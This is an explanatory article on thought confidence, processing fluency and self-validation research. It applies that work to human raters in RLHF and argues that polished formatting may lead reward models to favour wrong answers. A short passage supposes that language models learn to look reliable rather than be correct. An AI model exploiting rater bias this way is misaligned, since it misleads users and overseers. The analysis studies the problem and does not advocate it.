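# Thought confidence, processing fluency and the persuasive effect of polished text

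## How people judge a message, and what raters of AI answers are asked to do

Persuasion research is the part of social psychology that studies how messages change people's minds. Much of it concerns what a message contains, who delivers it and how hard the audience thinks about it. Psychologists have since added two other influences, thought confidence and processing fluency. Thought confidence is a person's sense that their own thoughts about a message are valid. According to the self-validation hypothesis, people rely more on thoughts they feel sure of. Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in and understand something. Either could make a text more or less persuasive for reasons unrelated to whether its claims are true.

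Companies that build the AI language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pay raters to compare the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. The answers often have headings, lists, bold type and smooth wording, which count as polish as long as they leave the claims unchanged. If polish raises raters' confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones, companies may be training their models to look reliable even when they are wrong.

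### Attitudes and the thoughts behind them

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation, from unfavourable to favourable, of something such as a campus policy, a detergent or a chatbot's answer. The thoughts behind an attitude, which psychologists also call cognitive responses, are whatever the person thinks in reaction to the message, such as "that would cost me money" or "that figure can't be right".

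Researchers usually collect thoughts by thought listing, in which people write down everything that comes to mind, either while they take in the message or afterwards from memory. Coders then mark each thought as favourable or unfavourable, and the researcher adds up or averages the marks. The result measures thought valence, which is whether a person's thoughts are mostly for or against the message, and it reliably predicts attitudes. But people leave some thoughts out. Huang and Hutchinson (2008), in *Counting every thought*, showed that less direct tasks, such as asking people to recognise thoughts they had had, can do better than listing when people are unwilling or unable to report certain thoughts. This could easily be true of a reader swayed by the tidy look of a page.

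Elaboration is the amount of careful thinking a person gives to a message. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) explains that the term strictly means thinking in which people add something of their own to the information supplied. It comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. They placed the ways attitudes change along a continuum of elaboration. At the high end, called the central route, people weigh the substance of the message. At the low end, called the peripheral route, they rely on simple cues such as the speaker's credentials.

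Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested this difference in an experiment published in 1981. Students received a message in favour of a new exam policy at their university. Some were told that the policy would start next year, and so affect them, and others that it would start in ten years, too late to affect them. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the source was either an expert or someone with little credibility. Among students who expected the policy next year, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones and the source made no difference. Among students who expected it in ten years, only the source mattered. Weak arguments from an expert were therefore fairly persuasive to people who were barely thinking about the message, but not to people who were thinking hard about it.

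In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar but less absolute pattern with magazine advertisements. The quality of the arguments had more effect on people with a stake in the product, while the endorser, either a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen, had more effect on people without a stake.

"Argument quality" in this literature describes how people respond to a message, not its logic or evidence, and this matters for any conclusion about AI answers. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) recounts, Petty and Cacioppo counted a message as strong if people told to think about it had mainly favourable thoughts, and as weak if those thoughts were mainly unfavourable. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the theory hard to refute. If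 careful thinkers in a study responded no differently to strong and weak arguments, a defender could always reply that the arguments had not really been strong and weak. A separate experiment, in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, suggests that the usual materials also mix how well an argument supports its point with how attractive the point is.

Neither objection overturns the finding that people who think more respond more to content. But a strong argument in this sense can be false, so evidence that careful readers respond to argument quality does not show that they favor true claims over false ones. An AI answer that is fluent, plausible and wrong could count as a strong message.

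On the classic account, attitude change depends on how much people think and on the direction of their thoughts, favourable or unfavourable. This leads to some predictions that are not obvious. Distraction makes a strong message less persuasive, because it interrupts favourable thoughts, and a weak message more persuasive, because it interrupts objections. Repetition has the opposite effects, because it gives people more chance to think the message through. Researchers left out how people regard their own thoughts. Two readers may give an answer equal attention and both think "this looks wrong", but one may trust the thought while the other dismisses it. A theory that covers only the amount and direction of thinking does not distinguish between them. Briñol and Petty call the thought itself primary cognition and the reaction to it secondary cognition, or metacognition, which means thinking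 about one's own thinking.

### What a rater does

Raters are people who score or compare model answers, often to produce training data. AI companies mostly keep the details of this work private, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes both the instructions and the results for a dataset made at NVIDIA. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

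In an invented example, a user asks why a phone that showed 40 percent charge switched itself off on a freezing day. The first answer, a plain paragraph, explains that cold slows the movement of charged particles inside the battery, so the voltage drops too low to run the phone. It adds that most of the charge is still there and becomes usable again once the phone warms up. The second answer has a bold heading, three numbered causes and a highlighted tip. It says that cold drains the battery, so the phone will need recharging before it works again. This more polished answer is wrong, but a rater with no background in chemistry may well not know that.

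Wang and colleagues encourage raters to search the web for facts but forbid them to consult another language model. For the battery question, a search might turn up people defending each explanation, leaving the rater to decide whom to believe. The rater then chooses one of seven options. Either answer can be slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither is valid. There is no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same scale for an earlier dataset and omitted ties to discourage raters from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. The rater also writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. None of the seven options records how sure the rater is. "Much better" describes the size of the gap between two answers, and a rater can choose it despite considerable private doubt.

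The instructions put correctness ahead of clarity. If one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, the rater should call the correct one much better. But they also ask raters to generally prefer answers made more readable by paragraphs, lists or tables, and they allow the verdict "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting. (If two answers seem tied, however, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one.) So a rater who fails to settle the facts about the battery goes on to judge clarity, and picks the wrong answer while following the instructions.

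Raters' written justifications give some idea of what they attend to. In a keyword count, Wang and colleagues found words about correctness in 49.4 percent of the justifications and words about coherence in 49.5 percent. The coherence list included "bulleted", "formatted" and "numbered". For science and engineering questions, where raters needed a relevant degree, correctness words appeared in 62.4 percent. These figures show how raters explain their choices, but not what moved them. As with thought lists, people may not report, or may not know, that the layout impressed them.

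Three to five raters usually judge each pair. In the 2024 dataset, their raw verdicts agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the pairs on which raters still differed widely or that ended in a tie, which raised agreement to 0.878. This filtering removes individual quirks but would not remove a preference that the raters share. If all three favour the tidier answer, their verdict stays in the data.

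### How the verdicts train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these verdicts. It relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, according to a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a language model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores an answer by predicting how much the raters would like it. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward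 model scored higher. This step used the reward model's scores instead of new human verdicts.

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability P that a rater will prefer the first is 50 percent, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P for the answers that raters chose, which raises their scores relative to those of the rejected answers. This calculation uses only the rater's choice, so the reward model gets no separate signal for whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its looks.

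Suppose, hypothetically, that when two answers make identical claims, raters choose the polished one 60 percent of the time. Polish is then worth the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 points of reward. Suppose also that on questions as hard to check as the battery one, raters choose the correct answer over an equally plain wrong one 60 percent of the time, so correctness is worth 0.41 points too. If the two effects simply add, a polished wrong answer earns the same reward as a plain right one, and a polished right answer earns more than either. A language model trained on that reward would get as much for adding headings as for getting the chemistry right, and adding headings is probably easier to learn.

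Human comparisons are now only one part of how models are trained. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey, describes three kinds of training that follow a model's first pass over large amounts of text: imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass a check, as in mathematics or programming. Polished wording doesn't help when a program checks the final number. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and Wang and colleagues likewise stress the need for human feedback where nobody can easily verify an answer. Companies still collect this feedback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company engages crowd workers for "preference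 selection", and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Biased raters are therefore a concern mainly for questions whose answers are hard to verify, which are also the ones where a user is least able to catch a mistake.

### The argument in four premises

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Confidence there means the answer's assured tone, whereas rater confidence is how sure a rater is that an answer is correct, or that their own verdict on it is right. It takes four premises to argue that polish raises rater confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and that this added confidence affects the verdicts.

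1. Formatting makes an answer easier to process.
2. Ease raises judged truth, liking or confidence.
3. Raters let this count when they judge model answers.
4. It does so for wrong answers as well as right ones.

None of these premises is absurd, but any of them could be false. Bullet points can break up a line of reasoning and make it harder to follow than a paragraph. The "or" in the premise about ease covers three different outcomes, and a person can enjoy reading a page without believing it. Raters have instructions to reward readability, so one who picks the formatted battery answer may simply be following them, with no change in what they believe about batteries. A clear layout might also make errors easier to spot, in which case polish would favor right answers over wrong ones, which is roughly what one would want.

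A claim that people prefer an answer "whether or not the answer is correct" needs a definite test, because most everyday comparisons can't show whether it is true. Lambert gives two answers to a question about how to sleep better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other has headings and lists, but also adds advice about morning light and alcohol and suggests seeing a clinician if the problem persists. Someone who prefers the formatted answer may just want the extra advice.

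A cleaner test uses one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The experimenter writes a plain and a polished version of each without changing the claims, shows each rater one of the four texts, and asks how sure the rater is that it is correct. Polish works independently of correctness if it raises confidence by about as much for the wrong answer as for the right one. Suppose polish raises average confidence in the correct battery answer from 60 to 70 percent. If it also raises confidence in the wrong answer from 50 to 60, its effect is independent of correctness. A fall from 50 to 45 would mean that polish helped raters catch the mistake. A rise from 50 to 53 would not meet this strict definition of independence, but raters would still be slightly surer of a wrong answer.

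## Thought confidence and the self-validation hypothesis

In 2002 the psychologists Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed the self-validation hypothesis, which holds that people rely more on thoughts they feel sure of. Someone who reads that cold drains a phone battery, for example, might think "that can't be right" but not trust the objection enough to act on it. The hypothesis applies to thoughts for a message as well as thoughts against it, so making readers more confident in their thoughts could make the message more or less persuasive, depending on what they were already thinking.

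### What counts as thought confidence

A person can have high thought confidence and be badly mistaken. In *Self-Validation Theory*, Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2023) point out that most metacognition researchers have studied whether confidence is accurate, for example whether people who feel sure of their answers on a knowledge test are right. Self-validation researchers study what people do with that feeling. If the hypothesis is correct, a false thought should affect someone's judgment as much as a true thought held with the same confidence.

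Researchers can measure thought confidence by asking people how confident they are in the thoughts they have just listed. They can also raise or lower it in an experiment. Either way, they need to distinguish it from several similar things. Suppose a student reads a proposal for compulsory final-year exams and thinks, "This would help graduates find jobs." A researcher could ask at least five different questions about that thought.

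| Concept | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Thought confidence | How sure are you that your thought is valid? |
| Attitude certainty | How sure are you of your overall opinion of the exams? |
| Likelihood of the consequence | How likely is it that the exams would help graduates find jobs? |
| Desirability of the consequence | How good would it be if they did? |
| Thought quality | (To an independent judge) How good is this thought? |

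Attitude certainty is probably the easiest to confuse with thought confidence. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, explain that an attitude can rest on thoughts, beliefs, feelings, memories or a person's view of their own past behaviour. A student could be sure that the exams would help graduates find jobs, equally sure that they would ruin the final term, and therefore unsure of the proposal as a whole. Someone else may be certain that they oppose the exams but no longer remember why, because, as Tormala and Rucker note, people often forget much of the information behind an attitude once they have formed it. Asking people only how sure they are of their opinion therefore can't establish that they have become more confident in particular thoughts.

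The likelihood and desirability of consequences come from the expectancy-value approach, an older explanation of attitudes that multiplies how likely each consequence seems by how good or bad it would be, then adds up the results. Likelihood in this sense is part of what a thought is about, so it differs from confidence in the thought. A student may be confident that the exams have only a one in ten chance of helping anyone. More confidence would make this student rely more on that pessimistic estimate, without making the benefit seem likelier. In practice, confidence and likelihood are harder to separate. For a student who thinks "this would help graduates find jobs", being sure of the thought is nearly the same as judging the benefit likely, so a careful study needs to measure both.

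If people feel more confident in better thoughts, and better thoughts have more influence anyway, confidence might just be a sign of thought quality and have no effect of its own. One of the 2002 studies checked for this.

### The hypothesis as an equation

The hypothesis is easiest to state as a regression, a statistical model that predicts one quantity from several others:

Attitude = b₀ + b₁ × Valence + b₂ × Confidence + b₃ × (Valence × Confidence) + error

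Valence is positive if a person's thoughts are mainly favourable, negative if they are mainly unfavourable, and zero if they are evenly mixed. Confidence is positive if the person is surer of their thoughts than average, and negative if they are less sure.

- b₀ is the predicted attitude of someone with evenly mixed thoughts and average confidence.
- b₁ is how strongly thoughts predict attitudes at average confidence. The classic account of persuasion, in which attitudes follow the direction of people's thoughts, needs only this term.
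- b₂ is the effect of confidence on people whose thoughts are evenly mixed. If feeling confident simply put people in a generous mood, b₂ would be positive.
- b₃ is the interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the level of the other. The self-validation hypothesis predicts that b₃ is above zero.
- The error is everything else that affects a person's attitude.

Collecting the terms in two different ways gives two predictions:

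Effect of valence = b₁ + b₃ × Confidence

Effect of confidence = b₂ + b₃ × Valence

If b₃ is positive, the first line means that thoughts predict attitudes better in people who are more confident in them. The second means that greater confidence makes attitudes more favorable when thoughts are sufficiently positive and less favorable when they are sufficiently negative. These are the same prediction because both lines share b₃, but researchers can test it using either line, and Petty, Briñol and Tormala used both.

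### Studies that measured confidence

In Study 1, 58 students reported how confident they were in their thoughts about a message. The coefficient linking thoughts to attitudes was .80 among those with high confidence and .24 among those with low confidence, so thoughts predicted attitudes much more strongly in the confident group. Coding high confidence as +1 and low as −1 makes b₁ the midpoint of these figures, .52, and b₃ half the distance between them, .28.

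Study 2 examined the effect of confidence in 107 participants. Among people with favourable thoughts, those who were more confident liked the proposal more (slope .62). Among people with unfavourable thoughts, those who were more confident liked it less (slope −.40). With favourable thoughts coded as +1 and unfavourable ones as −1, b₂ is .11 and b₃ is .51. The small b₂ is evidence against a general tendency for confident people to be positive about things, which would have made both slopes positive. The b₃ values from the two studies are not comparable, since they depend on how each study scaled its measures.

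In Study 2, people's confidence in their thoughts was unrelated to how judges rated the quality of those thoughts. This makes it unlikely that confident people's thoughts had more influence simply because they were better. A weak relationship between confidence and quality is still possible, because in a sample of 107, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about .19 in either direction.

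A bigger weakness of both studies is that the researchers didn't control which students felt confident. Students who already had strong opinions about the topic would probably feel sure of their thoughts, and their thoughts would agree with their attitudes because both came from those opinions. Students who rushed through the study might list thoughts that barely reflected their views and then report little confidence in them. Either case would produce the pattern in Study 1 even if confidence had no effect.

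### Studies that manipulated confidence

In Study 3, 82 participants listed their thoughts about a message. The researchers then induced confidence or doubt by having some recall occasions when they had felt confident and others recall occasions when they had felt doubt. These occasions were unrelated to the message. According to Briñol and colleagues, people misattribute the feeling. Someone who has just remembered a time of great confidence still feels some of it and mistakes it for confidence in whatever is on their mind, in this case the thoughts they have just listed.

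The procedure addresses several objections to Studies 1 and 2. Participants were randomly assigned to recall confidence or doubt, so strong prior opinions and careless responding should have been about equally common in both groups. They did this after listing their thoughts, so the memories could not have influenced what they listed. Thoughts again had more effect on attitudes when people were confident, but the result depended on how much people had thought about the message.

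Study 4 used a more direct method. Its 76 participants received either strong or weak arguments, listed their thoughts, and then got false feedback about how many of those thoughts matched other students' thoughts. Some heard that 87 percent did, which was meant to give them confidence, and others heard that only 8 percent did, which was meant to make them doubt. The researchers also measured need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard, and expected the feedback to matter mostly for people who scored high on it.

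These are the average attitudes of the students high in need for cognition, with higher numbers meaning more favourable attitudes:

| Feedback | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 percent match (high confidence) | 7.54 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| 8 percent match (low confidence) | 5.40 | 6.10 | −0.70 |

Confident students' average attitude was 7.54 after strong arguments and 3.97 after weak ones, a gap of 3.57 points. Doubtful students averaged 5.40 after strong arguments and 6.10 after weak ones, so they were 0.70 points more favourable after weak arguments. The hypothesis predicts only that doubt should narrow the gap, and a reversal this small could easily be due to chance.

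The differences within each column show the effect of confidence. Confidence raised attitudes by 2.14 points among students who had received strong arguments and lowered them by 2.13 points among those who had received weak ones. Averaging over both kinds of argument hides these effects because they nearly cancel, leaving confident and doubtful students with almost identical attitudes of about 5.75.

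The regression shows the same thing. Let argument quality stand in for valence, with strong arguments as +1 and weak ones as −1, and code high confidence as +1 and low as −1. The four averages then give:

Attitude = 5.75 + 0.72 × Valence + 0.00 × Confidence + 1.07 × (Valence × Confidence)

For a confident student who received strong arguments, this comes to 5.75 + 0.72 + 1.07 = 7.54. For a doubtful student who received the same arguments, the last term changes sign, giving 5.75 + 0.72 − 1.07 = 5.40. Confidence has essentially all of its effect through the interaction.

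### Why confidence can reduce persuasion

Making people more confident in their own thoughts can make a message less persuasive when those thoughts are mostly objections. A student who reads weak arguments for an exam policy, for example, mostly thinks of objections. Learning that 87 percent of those objections also occurred to other students gives the student a reason to trust them, so the student supports the policy less. A student who hears that hardly anyone else had the same objections may doubt them and give them less weight. The same weak message is therefore more persuasive to the second student.

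If the self-validation hypothesis is right, it is risky for a speaker to tell an audience to trust their instincts. The advice should help if the audience likes the case so far, but if they have been quietly finding flaws in it, the speaker would do better to leave them unsure. The hypothesis also affects how experiments should be designed. With only a strong message, self-validation and a simple positive effect of confidence both predict more favorable attitudes, so an experiment needs a weak message to distinguish them.

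More thinking, like more confidence, widens the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments. Distraction narrows it by reducing thinking. A difference in this gap between conditions could therefore come from elaboration, confidence or both. The best evidence that confidence mattered in Studies 3 and 4 is that people had already read the message and listed their thoughts before the experimenters raised or lowered their confidence.

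That argument isn't conclusive. A student who hears that only 8 percent of their thoughts match other people's might well go back over the message in their head and come up with new thoughts, some on the other side. Their attitude would then reflect a second round of thinking that the thought list doesn't include.

### How strong the 2002 evidence is

The four studies had 323 participants in total, all students, and the largest had only 107. We can roughly estimate the precision of Study 1's results by treating its two coefficients as correlations from two equal groups of 29. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the data, would then run from about .61 to .90 for confident students and from about −.14 to .56 for unconfident ones. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is not a very good explanation for the difference. But the size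 of the difference is uncertain. Thoughts might barely predict unconfident people's attitudes, or they might predict them only somewhat less well than they predict confident people's.

Study 4 divided fewer people into more groups. Two kinds of argument, two kinds of feedback and two levels of need for cognition make eight groups, with fewer than ten people in each on average. The key comparison is between the two gaps in the table, which differ by 3.57 − (−0.70) = 4.27 points. Assuming, for illustration, that attitudes within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from about 1.7 to 6.8. The whole interval is well above zero, but the true effect could be anywhere from fairly modest to enormous.

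The full claim is that confidence widens the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments, and does so more for people who think harder. This is a three-way interaction, and testing one reliably usually takes many more people than testing a simple difference. When a small study finds a significant three-way interaction, the estimate also tends to be too large, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample.

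The result of Study 3 was statistically significant when the researchers divided participants into three groups by how much they had thought about the message (their elaboration), but not when they divided them into two groups at the median. Using three groups is defensible, since a median split treats two people just either side of the middle as if they were opposites. But a result that depends on how the researcher divides participants deserves less trust, especially if the researcher could have chosen the division after seeing the data. Keeping elaboration as a continuous score would avoid the choice.

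Study 4 avoids that problem, but its result has an alternative explanation, which is conformity. A student who disliked the policy and learned that 87 percent of their thoughts matched other students' might conclude that most students disliked it, and go along with them. A student who liked the policy would move the other way for the same reason. Conformity would therefore produce much the same results as thought confidence. It can't explain Study 3, where participants learned nothing about other students' opinions, but Study 3's result is fragile, so each experiment only partly makes up for the other's main weakness.

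Still, later studies have found the same pattern many times. Requero (2020), in *Attitudes toward hiring people with disabilities*, ran two studies in which people first generated either positive or negative thoughts about a proposal. The first measured their confidence in those thoughts and the second manipulated it. In both studies, whether people's thoughts were positive or negative had more effect on their attitudes when confidence was high, and people with negative thoughts were less favourable to the proposal when they were more confident.

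These studies improve on the originals because Requero assigned the direction of thought directly instead of relying on "strong" and "weak" messages, which researchers define by the thoughts they provoke. But people who write negative thoughts on request may not believe them to begin with, so their confidence might matter more than it would for objections they had come up with on their own. Briñol and Petty were also co-authors, so the work is not an independent replication.

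The later studies that Briñol and colleagues review have the same limitation. They selected studies that the theory had guided, many of them run by the theory's own developers, so we can't tell from their review how many attempts failed and were never published. The number of confirmations makes it fairly unlikely that the basic interaction is a fluke, but it is much less clear how large the interaction is and how often it appears outside this group of researchers.

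### From one hypothesis to six postulates

In *Self-validation theory*, Briñol and Petty (2021) expanded the hypothesis into a general theory with six postulates. Its core claim, a broader version of the one from 2002, is that thoughts affect both judgment and action more when people see them as more valid. The postulates also cover why thoughts feel valid, which factors produce that feeling, what those factors mean to people, and when people rely on that feeling.

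According to the theory, people rely on a thought because it seems likely to be true (cognitive validation) or because they feel good about it (affective validation). Someone who comes up with a witty objection to the exam policy might enjoy it so much that it dominates their opinion, even though they aren't very confident that it is correct. Thought confidence, as the 2002 studies measured and manipulated it, belongs to cognitive validation. The two kinds of validation can conflict, because people sometimes have unpleasant thoughts that they consider true, such as the thought that they are bad at mathematics. Whether such a thought guides what they do may depend on which reaction is stronger.

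Briñol and colleagues also apply the theory beyond thoughts about persuasive messages, to anything a person has in mind, including goals, beliefs about oneself and a sense of identity. In one series of studies, Moreno, Briñol and Petty had students think either positively or negatively about themselves. The researchers then measured the students' confidence in those thoughts or manipulated it, for instance with the memory task from Study 3. Finally, the students took a knowledge test and mentally rotated geometric figures. Confidence improved the performance of students who had thought positively about themselves and worsened that of students who had thought negatively.

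Horcajo and colleagues found a similar effect among CrossFit athletes. They asked athletes how capable they thought they were at physical activities and how sure they were of those answers, then counted how many pull-ups each could do in a fixed time. Athletes' beliefs about their ability predicted the count better when they were more confident in those beliefs. More experienced athletes may simply know their abilities better, so a second study manipulated confidence with the memory task and measured vertical jumps before and after. Beliefs again had more effect on performance among athletes who had recalled confidence. Test scores and jumps are useful outcomes because participants can't adjust them as easily as a rating on a questionnaire.

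If confidence magnifies whatever a person is thinking, it should magnify conflict in someone whose thoughts are mixed. Durso and colleagues had people read about an employee whose behaviour was entirely good, entirely bad or a mixture, and then recall a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Next they had to promote or fire the employee. When the employee was entirely good or bad, people who felt powerful decided faster than people who felt powerless, as earlier research on power would suggest. When the employee was mixed, they decided more slowly. That result is hard to explain if feeling powerful simply makes people decisive, and it is among the more persuasive evidence for the theory because few people would have guessed it in advance. In the regression above, a person with evenly mixed thoughts has a valence of zero, so confidence has little effect on their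 attitude, but it can still make their decision harder.

According to Briñol and Petty, the sense that a thought is valid can come from factors relevant to the thought and from incidental ones. Good evidence for the thought would be relevant, and the credibility of a message's source can be. The memories in Study 3 were incidental, and in many experiments so are head nodding, feelings of power and the ease with which thoughts come to mind. Incidental factors are more troubling because they can make people surer of a thought without giving them any reason to believe it.

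The same factor can also raise or lower confidence depending on how the person interprets it and on the content of the thought. Someone who finds it easy to think of objections may take this as a sign that the objections are sound, which would raise confidence in them, or that they have only thought of the obvious ones, which might lower it. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, people read that a schoolchild had done well or badly on an intelligence test, listed their thoughts about the child, and only then learned whether the child's family was rich or poor. People were more confident in their thoughts, and relied on them more when judging the child's intelligence, if the family background fit the stereotype (a good score from a rich child or a bad score from a poor one).

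Judging whether a thought is valid takes extra effort, so people don't always do it. Briñol and colleagues argue that it requires both a thought to evaluate and enough motivation and ability to evaluate it. Study 3 gave this claim only shaky support, but the later evidence looks better. In three studies, Moreno and colleagues tested how well people's beliefs in their own abilities predicted their performance on social tasks such as recognising emotions and detecting lies. They measured elaboration in one study, used need for cognition in another and manipulated elaboration in the third. In all three, confidence mattered more among people who were thinking harder. The third study is especially useful because the manipulation came after the beliefs and confidence were in place, so more thinking could not have changed them.

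A separate series of studies examined whether people's identification with science predicted their interest in scientific work and their performance on related tasks. In one study, the researchers gave some participants a mental load to make thinking harder, and in another they varied how personally relevant the task was. Confidence again mattered more when people were able or motivated to think.

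If people are thinking very little, a feeling of confidence might still act as a simple cue, like an expert's name on a weak argument, and make them more favourable whatever they had thought. In the regression, this would show up as a positive b₂ instead of a positive b₃. The difference matters in practice because a cue helps every message, while self-validation helps only messages people were already inclined to accept.

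The last qualification is that people can only rely on thoughts that are salient, meaning on their mind at the time. Suppose a reader has two thoughts about an exam policy, "it would help with jobs" and "the writer seems pompous". When something makes the reader feel confident, they may become surer of whichever thought they are dwelling on. If that is the thought about the writer, an experimenter who assumes it was the one about jobs will misread the result.

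These qualifications make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If a manipulation of confidence has no effect, a defender can say that people were not thinking hard enough, that the manipulation meant something different to them, or that they had some other thought in mind. O'Keefe made much the same complaint about strong and weak arguments. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording which thoughts people have, how sure they are of each one and how hard they are thinking before looking at the outcome. The 2002 studies did much of this by collecting thoughts and measuring or manipulating confidence in them, so their results can count against the hypothesis as well as for it.

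## What makes people confident in their own thoughts

In one of the 2002 experiments, people who had just remembered a moment of confidence relied more on their thoughts about a message, even though the memory was unrelated to the message. Researchers have since reported similar effects for many other experiences. *Feeling prepared increases confidence in any accessible thoughts* (Carroll, Briñol and colleagues, 2020) lists feeling powerful, feeling happy, pushing out one's chest instead of slouching, and learning that a message came from an expert. Self-validation researchers call these validating variables because they make people more confident in whatever they are thinking.

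Carroll and colleagues again explain this as misattribution. People associate being prepared with being sure because preparation usually helps, so someone who feels well prepared for a job interview may feel surer of an unrelated opinion about tuition fees. If so, the effect should disappear once people notice where the feeling came from.

### Timing and effort

Confidence can only validate a thought that a person already has or is just having. If a student learns that an expert wrote an article in favour of compulsory exams before reading it, they may read more carefully or look harder for merits, which changes their thoughts. If they learn this afterwards, it mainly affects how far they trust the thoughts they have already had. Santos, Horcajo and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Attitudes About a Pro-Environmental Proposal Concerning Solar Power*, give this as the reason for putting the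 manipulation after the thought-listing task. Tormala, Briñol and Petty tested this in 2007 by describing a source as credible or not, either before or after the message. Credibility affected the direction of people's thoughts when they learned of it before the message, and their confidence in those thoughts when they learned of it afterwards.

According to Santos and colleagues, judging one's own thoughts also takes effort, so the effect of a fact about a source depends on how hard people are thinking. The fact can serve as a simple cue when people are hardly thinking, affect how much they think when their effort is moderate, and bias or validate their thoughts when they are thinking hard. This account gives a definite prediction only if the researcher fixes both timing and effort in advance.

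Polish doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because a rater sees the bold heading and numbered causes of the battery answer before having any thoughts about batteries, and keeps seeing them while thinking. Polish could validate thoughts as they form, and could also change which thoughts form. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing everyone the plain answer, collecting their thoughts, and only then showing some of them the formatted version.

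### Head nodding and sources revealed late

In experiments published in 2003, Briñol and Petty had people listen through headphones to arguments for campus identification cards. Some nodded while they listened, and others shook their heads. Nodding led to more favourable attitudes than shaking when the arguments were strong, but less favourable attitudes when they were weak.

In-Mind's *Embodied Persuasion*, an account by the researchers themselves, explains that psychologists had previously assumed that nodding either pushes people's thoughts in a favourable direction or works as a pleasant cue. Either way, nodding should have helped the weak arguments too. The self-validation explanation is that our own nodding gives us confidence in what we are thinking, just as other people's nodding gives us confidence in what we are saying. But people nodded during the message, so the timing doesn't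 rule out that nodding made them think harder, which would also widen the gap between strong and weak arguments.

Horcajo and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2010 study that Santos and colleagues describe. People read strong or weak arguments about a new company and listed their thoughts. They then learned that either 86 percent or 14 percent of their fellow students supported the company. Majority support made people with favourable thoughts more favourable towards the company and people with unfavourable thoughts less favourable, and the researchers traced the effect to thought confidence.

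The company study is better evidence than the 2002 experiment that gave people false feedback about whether others' thoughts matched theirs, because conformity could also explain the 2002 result. In the company study, conformity would have made everyone more favourable after hearing of majority support, but people who had read weak arguments became less favourable.

Support for a company could strengthen someone's objections to it, and a source's expertise seems to have the same effect. Tormala, Briñol and Petty reported in 2006 that when people had mostly negative thoughts about a message and only then learned its source, a credible source persuaded them less than one with little credibility. People may reason that information from an expert is probably accurate, so their reaction to it is probably sound. They might also think that if this is the best case an expert can make, the proposal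 must be poor.

Santos and colleagues studied shared taste in painters, which gives people hardly any reason for confidence in their thoughts. They asked 134 psychology students to read a message about solar power and list up to five thoughts. The students then learned that the message's writers either shared or did not share their preference between Kandinsky and Klee. Each student's thoughts received a score from −1 (all unfavourable) to 1 (all favourable), and the researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 1 to 9. Among students who shared the writers' taste, attitudes were 1.36 points more favourable for each one-point increase in the thought score, compared with 0.38 points among the others. The difference was 0.98 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 1.52).

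The details fit the simplest version of the hypothesis less well. The average thought score was 0.68, so few students can have had mainly unfavourable thoughts. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, a source with the same taste raised attitudes by about 0.2 points among students whose thoughts were all favourable, but lowered them by about 0.8 among students whose thoughts were evenly mixed. Confidence should have had little effect on the second group. Perhaps most students already liked solar power, and those who doubted their mixed thoughts fell back on that earlier opinion. It is hard to tell whether this is right, because the researchers didn't measure thought confidence.

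### The few-versus-many task

Ease of retrieval is how easy it feels to bring one's own thoughts or examples to mind, which is different from how easy a text feels to read. Interest in it goes back to 1973, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In their best-known experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women and said it contained more men. But they could also recall about 50 percent more of the famous names than of the others, so they might have judged by how easily the names came to mind or just by how many did.

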